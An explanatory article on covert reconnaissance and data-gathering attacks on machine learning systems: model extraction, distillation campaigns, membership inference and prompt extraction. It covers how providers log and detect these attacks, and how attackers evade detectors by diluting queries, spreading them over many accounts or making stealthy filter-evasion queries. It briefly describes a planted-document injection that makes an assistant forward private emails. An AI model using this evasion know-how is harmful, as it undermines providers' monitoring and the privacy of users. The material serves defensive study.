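# Detecting covert reconnaissance and data-gathering attacks on machine learning systems

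## What are reconnaissance and data-gathering attacks on machine learning systems?

Reconnaissance and data-gathering attacks on machine learning systems are attempts to obtain information about a system, or information held inside it, without changing the system. The central part of such a system is a model, a large collection of numbers (weights) that a training process has adjusted on example data until the model gives useful outputs. An attacker gathers information by putting questions to the model or by looking over the servers and documents around it. Many other well-known attacks interfere with the model, for example by slipping false examples into the training data (poisoning) or by planting a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when a chosen trigger appears.

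Reconnaissance means gathering information about a system in order to plan or improve a later attack. In a data-gathering attack, the information itself is the goal. The same act can serve either purpose, and a defender often cannot tell which from the act alone. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that copying a model is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker who knows a model's structure and weights can mount stronger attacks.

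An attack that only takes information is harder to notice than one that changes a system, because a change leaves the owner something to inspect. For example, Vassilev and colleagues describe a basic check against poisoned downloads in which a dataset's publisher releases cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints computed from the files) and the downloader recomputes them. After an attack that only took information, every hash still matches. Any evidence is in records of what people asked and did, or in the place where the information later turns up.

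Some attacks combine tampering with data gathering. For example, an attacker can plant an instruction in a document so that an AI assistant reading it forwards the user's private emails to a stranger. The attacker alters the document to take the emails, but the model stays the same.

### What an attacker can take

The model is an obvious target because training one takes data, computing power and expertise. Model extraction means building a copy of a model, or recovering part of it, from its answers to queries. In one example from the NIST taxonomy, Carlini and colleagues queried commercial language models (models that produce text) and worked out the previously unknown width of the models' internal layers. They also recovered the layer of weights that turns internal numbers into scores for possible next words.

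Jagielski and colleagues, whom Vassilev and colleagues cite, showed that extracting an exact copy of a model through queries is impossible. They also showed that building a functionally equivalent model is NP-hard, so no known method stays practical in the worst case as models grow. Attackers therefore usually settle for a copy that behaves much like the original. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The attacker sends queries to the target model, records the answers, trains a substitute model on the pairs, and uses the answers to choose more informative queries for the next round. Two quantities describe the result: the query budget, which is how many queries the attacker can make, and fidelity, which is how closely the substitute matches the target.

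Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with permission, often to make a smaller and cheaper model. Without permission, it is a form of model extraction, and AI companies have reported such campaigns. Someone who instead breaks into a server and copies the model's weights gets the exact model without needing to query it.

Other attacks try to learn about a model's training data. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in that data. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Property inference targets the dataset as a whole, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute. Training-data extraction gets a model to reproduce text or images it was trained on, and attackers can extract more when they already know more. Vassilev and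 colleagues report that researchers have recovered fragments of copyrighted *New York Times* articles by supplying a single sentence and letting the language model continue.

Developers who build an application on a language model usually give it hidden instructions, called the system prompt, which set its role and limits. An attacker may want these instructions because they can be a trade secret, or because they show which requests the application will refuse. In experiments cited by the NIST taxonomy, a handful of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. An attacker may also be able to get the prompt without querying the model, since the same text may be in a configuration file, according to *Extract LLM System Prompt* by MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains widely used catalogues of attack methods. Models can leak other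 information too. MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage* lists three sources: the training data, the documents and databases connected to the model, and other users of the same model.

Reconnaissance can also target tooling, meaning the software, servers, credentials and data stores that people use to build and run a model. MITRE's *Active Scanning* covers attackers who scan a company's network for AI development tools or public chat agents. It also covers attackers who email an organisation's service addresses and read the replies for signs that an AI agent is managing the inbox. If one is, the attacker may be able to use the inbox to reach a model with access to company data.

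### How queries reach a hosted model, and what the provider can log

Most customers never have a copy of the model they use. It runs on the provider's computers, and they reach it through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. The customer opens an account, receives a secret key, and includes the key in each request. The provider runs the model on the input and returns the output, usually for a fee per query. Zhao and colleagues note that the interface shows only inputs and outputs, not the model's structure or parameters. Some interfaces return only a label or a text, while others also return the probabilities the model assigned to the alternatives, which helps anyone trying to copy the model.

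All of this passes through the provider. The provider needs an account and a means of payment to bill a customer, and a network address to return an answer. It can also record the time, the prompt and the answer. It can use these records to investigate who sent a query, what the query was, and whether a thousand queries from different accounts belong together. But if a customer builds a public application on the API, the provider may see only one account and one server address for thousands of people.

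Providers may not keep everything they can log. OpenAI tells developers that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of automatic classifiers, and that it keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Some business customers instead use "zero data retention", under which OpenAI discards prompts and responses once it has processed the request. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the drawback that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction on its own. It is testing a system that would look for patterns across related interactions and send the company a narrow warning signal without the underlying text. By contrast, Anthropic requires 30 days of retention from business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5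 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

These retention choices affect whether a provider can detect copying. A single extraction query can look like any other question, so most of the evidence is in the pattern across many queries. A provider that discards each exchange can't see that pattern unless it keeps some summary, and a 30-day log will hold only part of an attack spread over several months.

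### Where the standard classifications place these attacks

Most of the vocabulary comes from two reference works. One is the NIST taxonomy, which sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to violate. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's use of the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes it produce wrong outputs. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted or proprietary information. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on use. Data-gathering attacks on models belong under privacy compromise. The label is a little misleading, since it covers the theft of weights even where no person's privacy is at stake. Vassilev and colleagues explain that traditional cybersecurity would use the term "confidentiality", but their field uses "privacy" for both confidentiality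 and privacy.

Attacks are also classified by the capabilities an attacker needs. Poisoning requires control over the training data or the model, while most privacy attacks require only query access, which every paying customer has.

MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics and techniques used against AI systems, follows the stages of an attack more closely than the NIST taxonomy does. It includes the scanning and background research that come before an attack, while the NIST taxonomy leaves attacks on the platforms around a model to ordinary cybersecurity. ATLAS is now updated monthly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from one collaborative project that began in 2024.

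| What the attacker learns | NIST class | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour, structure or weights | Model extraction | Exfiltration via AI Inference API |
| Whether a record was in the training data | Membership inference | Exfiltration via AI Inference API |
| Text from the training data | Training data extraction | LLM Data Leakage |
| Hidden instructions | Prompt extraction | Extract LLM System Prompt |
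| Tools and services around the model | None | Active Scanning |
| Published facts about the target's models | None | Search Open Technical Databases |

Exfiltration usually means moving stolen data or model weights out of the owner's systems. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* extends the term to information that an attacker obtains from the model's ordinary answers, without moving any files.

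MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defences that links attack techniques to digital artifacts, which are the files, logs or network traffic that a defender might examine. D3FEND does not yet list any artifacts for the five techniques in the table. Defenders may still have evidence to examine, but the missing entries suggest that this part of the field is young.

### Where traces may appear

Model extraction, membership inference and attempts to read hidden instructions all work by querying the model, so the query log is the natural place to look for them. Hosts (the machines that store and run the model) and the networks connecting them may hold traces of scanning, unfamiliar logins or a large file being transferred out. Sometimes the stolen material itself is the evidence. A rival model may give suspiciously similar answers, or private text may appear where it should not, long after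 the logs have expired.

Some data-gathering leaves no trace in any of these places. MITRE's *Search Open Technical Databases*, the ATLAS entry, describes attackers who read a company's research papers and technical blogs to learn which model architecture it uses, then build a similar model to practise on, all without contacting the company. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional computer intrusions, has an entry of the same name. That entry, *Search Open Technical Databases* (2020), warns that such searching may happen outside the target's view, and that much of it is so common that trying to flag it would produce many false alarms. It advises defenders to watch for later stages of the attack, such as the first break-in, and to publish less.

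Many applications rely on the same few large models, which creates a related blind spot. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* describes attackers who use their own legitimate access to a model to find its weaknesses, then attack applications that depend on it. The model's provider may have a record of all those queries, but the application's owner has no record of the attacker's activity until the attack itself begins.

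### Error rates and the rarity of attackers

When an attack does leave a trace, the defender still has to distinguish it from benign traffic, meaning the queries of ordinary users. A detector typically gives each case a suspicion score and raises an alarm above some threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers often summarize this trade-off with the area under the curve (AUC), which averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates. A detector can have a high AUC and still catch few attacks at the very low false positive rates that a large service needs.

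The two rates alone do not tell an operator how far to trust an alarm. That depends also on the base rate, which is how common attacks are among all the cases examined. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are hostile, and a detector that catches 90% of hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It catches 90 attackers. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent customers. Of roughly 1,090 alarms, 90 are right, or about 8%. In general, with true positive rate *T*, false positive rate *F* and base rate *b*:

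share of alarms that are right = *T* × *b* / (*T* × *b* + *F* × (1 − *b*))

Even if the detector caught all 100 attackers, the share of its alarms that are correct would rise only to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold instead, to 0.01%, would raise it to 47%. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is also the limiting factor for detectors on ordinary computer networks. The base rate matters just as much. If 10,000 of the million accounts were hostile, 90% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

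An alarm that is right 8% of the time can still be useful. After such an alarm, the chance that a given account is hostile rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 12. That can justify a closer look by a human analyst, but hardly an automatic ban, which would hit about eleven innocent customers for every attacker. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is costly, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless.

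The number of false alarms also depends on what the detector counts as a case. The example tests each account once. If the provider ran the same test every day for 30 days, and errors on different days were independent, about 3% of innocent customers, or nearly 30,000 people, would trigger at least one alarm. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a customer with unusual but honest habits tends to look unusual every day. Fewer people would therefore be flagged, but the same people would be flagged repeatedly.

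## Why would an attacker hold back?

An attacker who takes information unnoticed can usually come back for more. Detection may end the attacker's access, which gives them a reason to use it sparingly. That reason is stronger when they have more to lose and would find it harder to replace.

### What detection costs the attacker

An attacker who is caught most often loses an account. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts suspected of distillation. After a ban, the attacker needs a new account, a new payment method and perhaps a new identity to get past the provider's checks. Replacing accounts can be cheap for someone who buys them in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of fraudulent accounts in which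 a new account replaces each one the company bans.

Losing a vulnerability is usually worse for an attacker than losing an account, because a new account doesn't help once the provider has fixed the vulnerability. The vulnerability may be a flaw in a server's software, or an API feature that reveals more about the model than the provider intended.

A provider can also leave the account open and make its answers worse. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint US advisory, recommends subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. Providers can also switch suspects to weaker models without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Unlike a banned attacker, who knows to stop, an attacker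 who gets worse answers may keep paying for them and train a model on them. To avoid this, attackers have to check the quality of what they collect, and NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies already do. The tactic also has a drawback for the provider, since an innocent customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

Finally, detection can reveal who is behind an attack. Anthropic says it traced the accounts used in one campaign to specific researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Such exposure may matter more to a company with foreign customers than losing the accounts.

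### A model of when to wait

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models an attacker who has a way into a target's computers, called a resource, and must choose when to use it. Using the resource brings a gain now but may alert the target. Saving it for a better occasion risks the target finding and fixing the weakness first.

Two probabilities describe the resource. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work if the attacker leaves it alone. Axelrod and Iliev cite figures that help estimate both. Attacks using zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) lasted 312 days on average. Over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the vulnerabilities found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, so *P* for such flaws is close to 1. A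 flaw can remain useful even after public disclosure, since about 30% of disclosed vulnerabilities were still unpatched a month later.

The attacker knows today's stakes, *s*, meaning the gain from using the resource now, but knows only the probabilities of future stakes. Let *V* be the value of having the resource at the start of a period, before that period's stakes are known. Let *w* be the discount factor, so that a gain next period counts *w* times as much as the same gain now. The attacker then compares:

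value of using the resource now = *s* + *wSV*

value of holding it = *wPV*

Using it is better when *s* + *wSV* is greater than *wPV*. In other words, the attacker should act only when the stakes exceed a threshold (*T* here stands for the threshold, not the true positive rate):

*T* = *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The difference *P* − *S* is how much using the resource raises the risk of losing it. The threshold *T* is therefore the future value that the attacker expects to lose by acting today. If acting adds no risk, *T* is zero and the attacker has no reason to wait.

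*V* depends in turn on how well the attacker chooses future occasions. Suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The attacker can always get *wPV* by holding, and gains an extra *s* − *T* whenever the stakes exceed *T*. This happens with probability 1 − *T*, and the average extra gain is then (1 − *T*)/2. So:

*V* = *wPV* + (1 − *T*)²/2

With *w* = *P* = 0.9, solving the two equations together gives these results for a noisy resource and a nearly silent one:

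| | Noisy (*S* = 0.3) | Nearly silent (*S* = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, *T* | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Chance that a period's stakes justify use | 56% | 90% |
| Value of the resource with the best threshold | 0.82 | 2.15 |
| Value if the attacker never waits | 0.68 | 2.13 |

Waiting for an important occasion makes a noisy break-in about 20% more valuable, but makes nearly silent data-gathering only about 1% more valuable. An attacker therefore has good reason to save the break-in and little reason to delay the data-gathering.

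Reconnaissance may put something more valuable at risk. Suppose an attacker scans a company's servers to prepare for a break-in, and the company would fix the flaw the break-in depends on if it noticed the scan. *V* is then the value of the break-in. If *V* is 10, on a scale where the scan itself yields at most 1, the threshold for the nearly silent scan is 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, so the same small risk justifies as much restraint as the noisy resource did.

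Cheap replacement accounts have the opposite effect. If an attacker who loses an account can buy another for the next period at a price *c* lower than *V*, the loss is only *c*, and the threshold becomes *w*(*P* − *S*)*c*. With *S* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.05, the threshold falls from 0.44 to about 0.03, so the attacker rarely gains by delaying even very noisy use.

Whether an attacker waits also depends on how much the stakes vary. Axelrod and Iliev found that when the stakes are constant, the best policy is to use the resource at once and for as long as it works, however noisy it is, because waiting can't bring a better occasion. Their example is criminals who exploit stolen credit card details. Distillation looks fairly similar, since one useful answer is often worth about as much as the next. When a few occasions matter far more than the rest, the attacker does better to wait. Axelrod and Iliev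 therefore warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see in quiet times, because an attacker may be saving a resource for a crisis.

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four real cases. One was Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Its persistence was probably low because it relied on four zero-days, and its designers had taken great care to make it stealthy. Low persistence and high stealth both favour early use. Another case was Chinese military espionage, which continued at moderate stakes even though targets often discovered it. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the attackers expected their resources to expire soon, or expected high stealth against poorly defended targets.

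These explanations are plausible, but Axelrod and Iliev inferred *S* and *P* after the events, which makes it easy to fit the model to almost any timing. They did judge one case, China's 2010 halt to rare-earth exports, a mistake by the model's standards. The halt prompted other countries to develop their own supplies. The model is more useful for showing what makes waiting worthwhile than for predicting when a particular attacker will act.

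### Restraint without detection

An attacker may also hold back because getting in takes a lot of effort or money and access may not last. In *FlipIt* (2013), van Dijk, Juels and colleagues studied a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource such as a password. Either player can take control at any time by making a move: the attacker steals the password, or the defender resets it. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time they spend in control, minus a penalty proportional to how often they move.

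Suppose the defender resets the password at regular intervals and the attacker steals it at regular intervals, each from a random starting point, with thefts no more frequent than resets. Each theft then falls at a random moment between two resets, so the attacker keeps the password for half that interval on average. If a theft must yield more than 10 days of control on average to be worthwhile, the attacker's best choice is to drop out when the defender resets the password more often than every 20 days. In general, if a theft must yield more than *k* days of control, the defender can drive the attacker out by resetting more often than every 2*k* days.

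If the defender gives up the equivalent of only one day of control for each reset, the game has an equilibrium. The defender resets every 20 days, the attacker steals the password every 200 days, and neither can do better by changing only their own pace. The attacker is in control 5% of the time and gives up exactly as much for the thefts as that control is worth.

Axelrod and Iliev's attacker waits because using a resource may expose it, whereas the attacker in FlipIt moves rarely because each theft takes a lot of effort and the next reset will undo it. A defender can therefore discourage attacks, even without detecting any, by making routine resets easy and frequent. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extended the game to systems with several resources, which better matches a company with many servers and credentials.

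This defence works only against attackers who need continuing access, because resetting a password doesn't take back data that someone has already copied. Van Dijk and colleagues say their game suits attackers seeking persistent control more than those with a one-time mission. They also point out that the use of some stolen secrets is much harder to detect than the use of others. A thief can read messages with a stolen decryption key without any obvious sign, but using a stolen signing key is riskier because someone may notice a message that the real owner never signed.

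### When some queries cost more than others

Someone who probes an AI service sends many queries and decides repeatedly whether to act or wait, since some queries are more likely to cause trouble than others. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) studies this problem for attackers trying to get a forbidden image past a content filter. The attacker submits altered versions of the image and sees only whether the filter accepts or rejects each one. The goal is to fool the filter, but the queries along the way are a form of reconnaissance.

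Earlier researchers had measured the cost of such attacks by the total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues argued that a rejected ("flagged") query costs the attacker much more, because enough of them can get an account suspended. They proposed this measure:

cost = *Q*<sub>total</sub> × *c*<sub>0</sub> + *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> × *c*<sub>flagged</sub>

Here *Q*<sub>total</sub> is the total number of queries, *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> is the number flagged, *c*<sub>0</sub> is the base cost of any query, and *c*<sub>flagged</sub> is the additional cost of each flagged query. The existing attacks were badly designed by this measure. In tests on a standard image classifier, 50% to 84% of their queries were flagged.

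Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to do more of their searching among images that the filter accepts. This cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but the number of extra queries needed varied enormously. In a test on a commercial filter for sexual content, the stealthier attack needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172, and 311 queries in total instead of 225. It made 86 more queries to avoid 93 flags, which is worthwhile if a flag is about as bad for the attacker as an extra query. The stealthiest version of another type of attack reduced flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 while making 350 to 1,400 times as many queries overall. That makes sense only if a flagged query is roughly 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary one.

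Such a ratio may be realistic on social media. Facebook allowed users to upload 1,000 photos to an album, but restricted an account after seven rule violations. If the attacker used up one account for every seven flags, the stealthier attack on the commercial filter would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. This is an estimate, because the commercial filter didn't penalise flagged queries.

Later work questioned whether these attacks are stealthy or cheap enough. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that stealthy attacks could make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that the unflagged queries also cost something.

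Model extraction can involve the same trade-off. An attacker who wants to copy a filter needs examples that it rejects as well as examples that it accepts, so some queries must be flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues noted this but didn't measure how many. Their measure, which is based on flagged queries, fits distillation from a language model less well, because a provider would reject few of those queries individually and the evidence is mostly in the pattern across them. They also excluded defences that examine sequences of queries from their analysis. Against those defences, sending many more harmless-looking queries could make an attacker easier to detect.

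### What restraint costs in time

The obvious way to avoid a suspicious pattern is to ask less often. For distillation, this quickly becomes impractical. Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, another Chinese AI company. At 100 queries a day, one account would need 34,000 days, or about 93 years, to make 3.4 million. A thousand accounts would need 34 days. The same calculation for the three campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 gives:

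| Campaign | Exchanges | One account | 100 accounts | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 4.1 years | 15 days | 1.5 days |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 93 years | 340 days | 34 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 356 years | 3.6 years | 130 days |

The number of accounts an attacker needs depends on the total volume, the daily rate per account and the deadline:

accounts = total queries / (queries per account per day × days)

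An attacker who wants 3.4 million answers in 30 days needs about 1,130 accounts if each sends 100 queries a day, or about 11,300 if each sends 10. An attacker who holds back on each account therefore has to open and coordinate more of them, which gives the provider something else to look for. In DeepSeek's campaign, Anthropic found identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts.

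A large pool of accounts is also hard to keep entirely hidden. If each of 1,000 accounts independently has a 1% chance of being caught during a campaign, the provider will catch 10 on average, and the chance that it catches none is about 1 in 23,000. Spreading the work across accounts protects the attacker less if they share a payment method or network address, because one discovery can then lead the provider to many of the rest.

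### What the reported campaigns chose

The known distillers chose to send queries in high volume. Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across the three campaigns. A later operation may have been much larger. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a news site's summary, puts one operation by Alibaba at 151 million exchanges.

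Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages about 670 each, which could be a week at about 100 a day or one very busy day, so the total doesn't rule out some restraint on each account. Other evidence suggests that many operators were in a hurry. Help Net Security's list of warning signs from the US advisory includes accounts in use around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits. The operators appear to have used large pools of accounts mainly to get around limits and survive bans, without slowing down much.

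Two reasons for this choice follow from Axelrod and Iliev's model. The accounts were replaceable, so losing one mattered little. The opportunity was also short-lived, because a copied model loses value when a better one appears. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A slower campaign would have meant spending months copying a model that competitors had already overtaken.

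Public exposure evidently didn't persuade Moonshot to stop taking data from Anthropic's models. Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot in February 2026. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI reported that Moonshot had taken a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a model whose system card Anthropic published in June.

Spoiled answers and tighter limits may give attackers more reason to hold back than bans have. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) claimed that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. If an attacker gets only a tenth as much usable data per query, a job that took 1,000 accounts 34 days would take 340. The attacker could add accounts, but might also try harder to stay unnoticed.

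The reported campaigns are a biased sample, since a provider can report only what it has detected. Slower distillers may exist, but their query rate limits how much they can collect before the model they are copying goes out of date. Restraint is much easier for an attacker who needs less data. Someone who wants a system prompt may need only a handful of queries, and could lose almost nothing by spreading them over a month.

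## Can the stream of queries show that a model is being copied?

Single extraction queries look ordinary partly because attackers draw them from the kinds of text that honest customers also send. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports that published attacks on language models take their queries from sources such as Wikipedia text, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions.

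Liu and colleagues tested how well existing tools detect single extraction queries. One tool, DATE, learns what normal text looks like and flags text that differs. Its AUC was between 70% and 96% in its original tests but 49.5% on extraction queries, where guessing would give 50%. Another method, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a query lies from the average ordinary query. Its AUC fell from over 97% to 70%.

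In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) give two more reasons for not judging queries one by one. A separate alarm for every odd query could overwhelm a security team, and honest customers sometimes send odd queries too. Most detectors therefore look at a sequence of queries, from one account or from many together.

### Estimating what a customer has learned

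Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, designed a monitor that estimates how much of a model a customer could already rebuild. (MLaaS, or machine learning as a service, means selling access to a hosted model.) They built it for decision trees, which put each case through a series of simple tests until it reaches a "leaf" with an answer. The monitor trains its own tree on the customer's queries and the model's answers, as an attacker would. It then checks how well that tree does on examples supplied by the model's owner.

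The check relies on entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of examples is. If a share *p*<sub>i</sub> of the examples belongs to class *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub>. It is zero when all the examples belong to one class and highest when the classes are equally common. A good tree sorts the examples into leaves that each hold mostly one class, so the average entropy within the leaves is lower than the entropy of the whole set. This reduction is the tree's information gain, and the monitor compares it with that of the original model:

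extraction status = 100 × information gain of the customer's tree / information gain of the owner's tree

The owner gets a warning when the status passes a chosen threshold.

A second version of the monitor doesn't need to store the queries. For each leaf of the original tree, it records the lowest and highest values the customer has tried for every feature. These limits define a box within the leaf, and the combined volume of the boxes shows how much of the input space the customer has covered. This works only for numerical features.

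Both versions can also assess customers as a group. In one test, ten simulated attackers queried a model that predicts people's happiness from survey data. After 1,000 queries each, the extraction status was 28% for a single attacker, 51% for a group of three and 69% for a group of five. To pick a group of five from 1,000 customers, Kesarwani and colleagues add one customer at a time, always choosing the one who would contribute most. This takes about 5,000 comparisons, while checking every possible group would take more than 8 trillion.

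A high group score shows what several customers could know if they pooled their answers, not that they pooled them. A single customer's high score can also mislead, since an honest customer may explore large parts of the input space. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) raised this objection in *PRADA* and noted that nobody had measured how many false alarms it would cause. The method would also be very expensive for a language model, because the provider would have to train a trial copy on each customer's data.

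### Looking for unnatural distances between queries

Juuti and colleagues looked for signs of the attack itself in the distances between the images a customer submitted. Attackers on image classifiers often made many altered versions of a few real images, changing each by a fixed amount, so the same distances kept recurring. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the researchers expected the distances between honest customers' images to do much the same.

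For each new image from a customer, the PRADA detector finds the closest earlier image that the model put in the same class and records the distance between them. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops the extreme values and applies the Shapiro-Wilk test, which produces a number *W* between 0 and 1. The less the distances resemble a normal distribution, the lower *W* is. PRADA raises an alarm when *W* falls below a threshold.

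On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks of this kind after 120 and 130 queries, without false alarms. This was still late for such an easy task, because Juuti and colleagues' figures suggest that the better attack's copy already agreed with the original on about 83% of test images. Another 100,000 queries would have raised that to 98%.

A model for recognising traffic signs was harder to protect. A threshold strict enough to catch every attack caused few false alarms for most simulated customers, but many for a simulated car that photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached. The car, like the attacker, sent series of very similar images.

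Juuti and colleagues also estimated that an attacker trying to avoid detection by hiding the attack among harmless queries would need at least three to ten of them for every useful one. An attacker with enough accounts could avoid PRADA more easily, because it examines each customer separately. *KnockoffNets*, an attack that sends natural images from another dataset instead of altered ones, needs neither method. *D-ADD* (2025) confirmed that it produces distances that PRADA classifies as normal.

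### Comparing an account with the training data

Pal and colleagues designed VarDetect to catch attackers who send either unrelated or altered images. It uses a neural network to reduce each image to 32 numbers, which give its position in a "latent space". The network learns to place the protected model's training images in one region of this space and noisy versions of them in another. VarDetect then measures how far an account's last 100 queries lie, as a group, from the training images, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Liu and colleagues later applied MMD to language models.

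Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on models for clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. With a threshold of 0.5, it caught attackers who sent random noise, altered images or unrelated photographs, and it flagged no honest customers. The results were sensitive to the threshold. At 1.0, VarDetect missed the unrelated photographs on two of the three tasks. At 0.25, it flagged honest customers on two tasks because they sent related images of kinds that weren't in the training data, such as other types of clothing. These results show only whether each type of user set off an alarm, so they don't give a false positive rate.

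Blocking an account at the first alarm cut the accuracy of the attacker's copy of the clothing model from 81% to 12% when the queries were unrelated photographs, but only from 85% to 76% when they were altered images of clothing. As with PRADA, an attacker who already had some realistic images learned a lot before the alarm.

Attackers could also dilute their attack queries with harmless ones. On the clothing model, with a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect caught attackers when attack queries made up 15% of what they sent, but missed them at 5%. The provider could lower the threshold further, but 0.25 was already low enough to flag honest customers with unfamiliar clothes.

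### Looking for near-duplicates

SEAT, a detector that Zhang, Chen and Wagner proposed in 2021, flags accounts that send many similar queries. Zhao and colleagues describe its main component as an encoder trained to recognise similar queries even when an attacker tries to disguise them. According to Liu and colleagues, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts in its original tests on 13 sets of images, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

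Near-duplicate queries are also a sign that someone is looking for the point where a classifier changes its answer. The attacks on image filters described earlier search for this point by submitting hundreds of altered versions of one picture. Juuti and colleagues noted that such attacks usually take thousands of queries to produce one successful image, and suggested that stored queries could reveal the attacks.

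Chen, Carlini and Wagner developed this idea in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Their detector compares each new image with earlier ones from the same account, and raises an alarm if the closest ones are too similar. Blacklight, a detector from 2022, stores short fingerprints computed from pieces of each image and looks for queries that share many of them. It compares fingerprints from all accounts, so attackers benefit less from spreading their queries across accounts. Neither design is suited to detecting the copying of a language model, because the attacker can ask thousands of different questions.

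### Judging images without stored history

Detectors that keep a history for each account are vulnerable to attackers who use many accounts, and they don't suit a provider that deletes queries immediately. *SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore returns to scoring queries one at a time. It hides part of each image and reconstructs the whole with a network trained on the provider's own images. The network reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so a large error is suspicious.

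Altered versions of familiar images often reconstruct well, so SAME adds a second check. It gives the reconstruction to an auxiliary model, trained to match the provider's model, and compares the two models' answers. The score for an image *x* with reconstruction *x̂* is:

*S*(*x*) = *α*‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + (1 − *α*)‖*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x̂*)‖²

Here *F* is the provider's model, *G* is the auxiliary model, and *α* sets the balance between the two checks.

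On handwritten digits, catching 95% of the queries in a *KnockoffNets* attack meant wrongly flagging 1.3% of honest queries. For an attack with altered images, the figure was 27%. On small colour photographs, the figures were 44% and 57%. Xie and colleagues also ran a test on the photographs in which only 1% of queries were malicious. Catching 95% of those meant flagging 61% of the honest queries, so only about 1.5% of the flagged queries would have been malicious.

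SAME relies on malicious images looking different from the model's usual inputs. It often works for digits because they are so uniform, but it works much less well for varied photographs. A general-purpose language model receives even more varied inputs.

### Comparing a window of text queries with benign traffic

Liu and colleagues designed their detector for language models. It tests a window of 1,500 queries, which may come from one account, several accounts or the whole service. An existing language model turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then uses MMD to compare the window's embeddings with those of past benign traffic.

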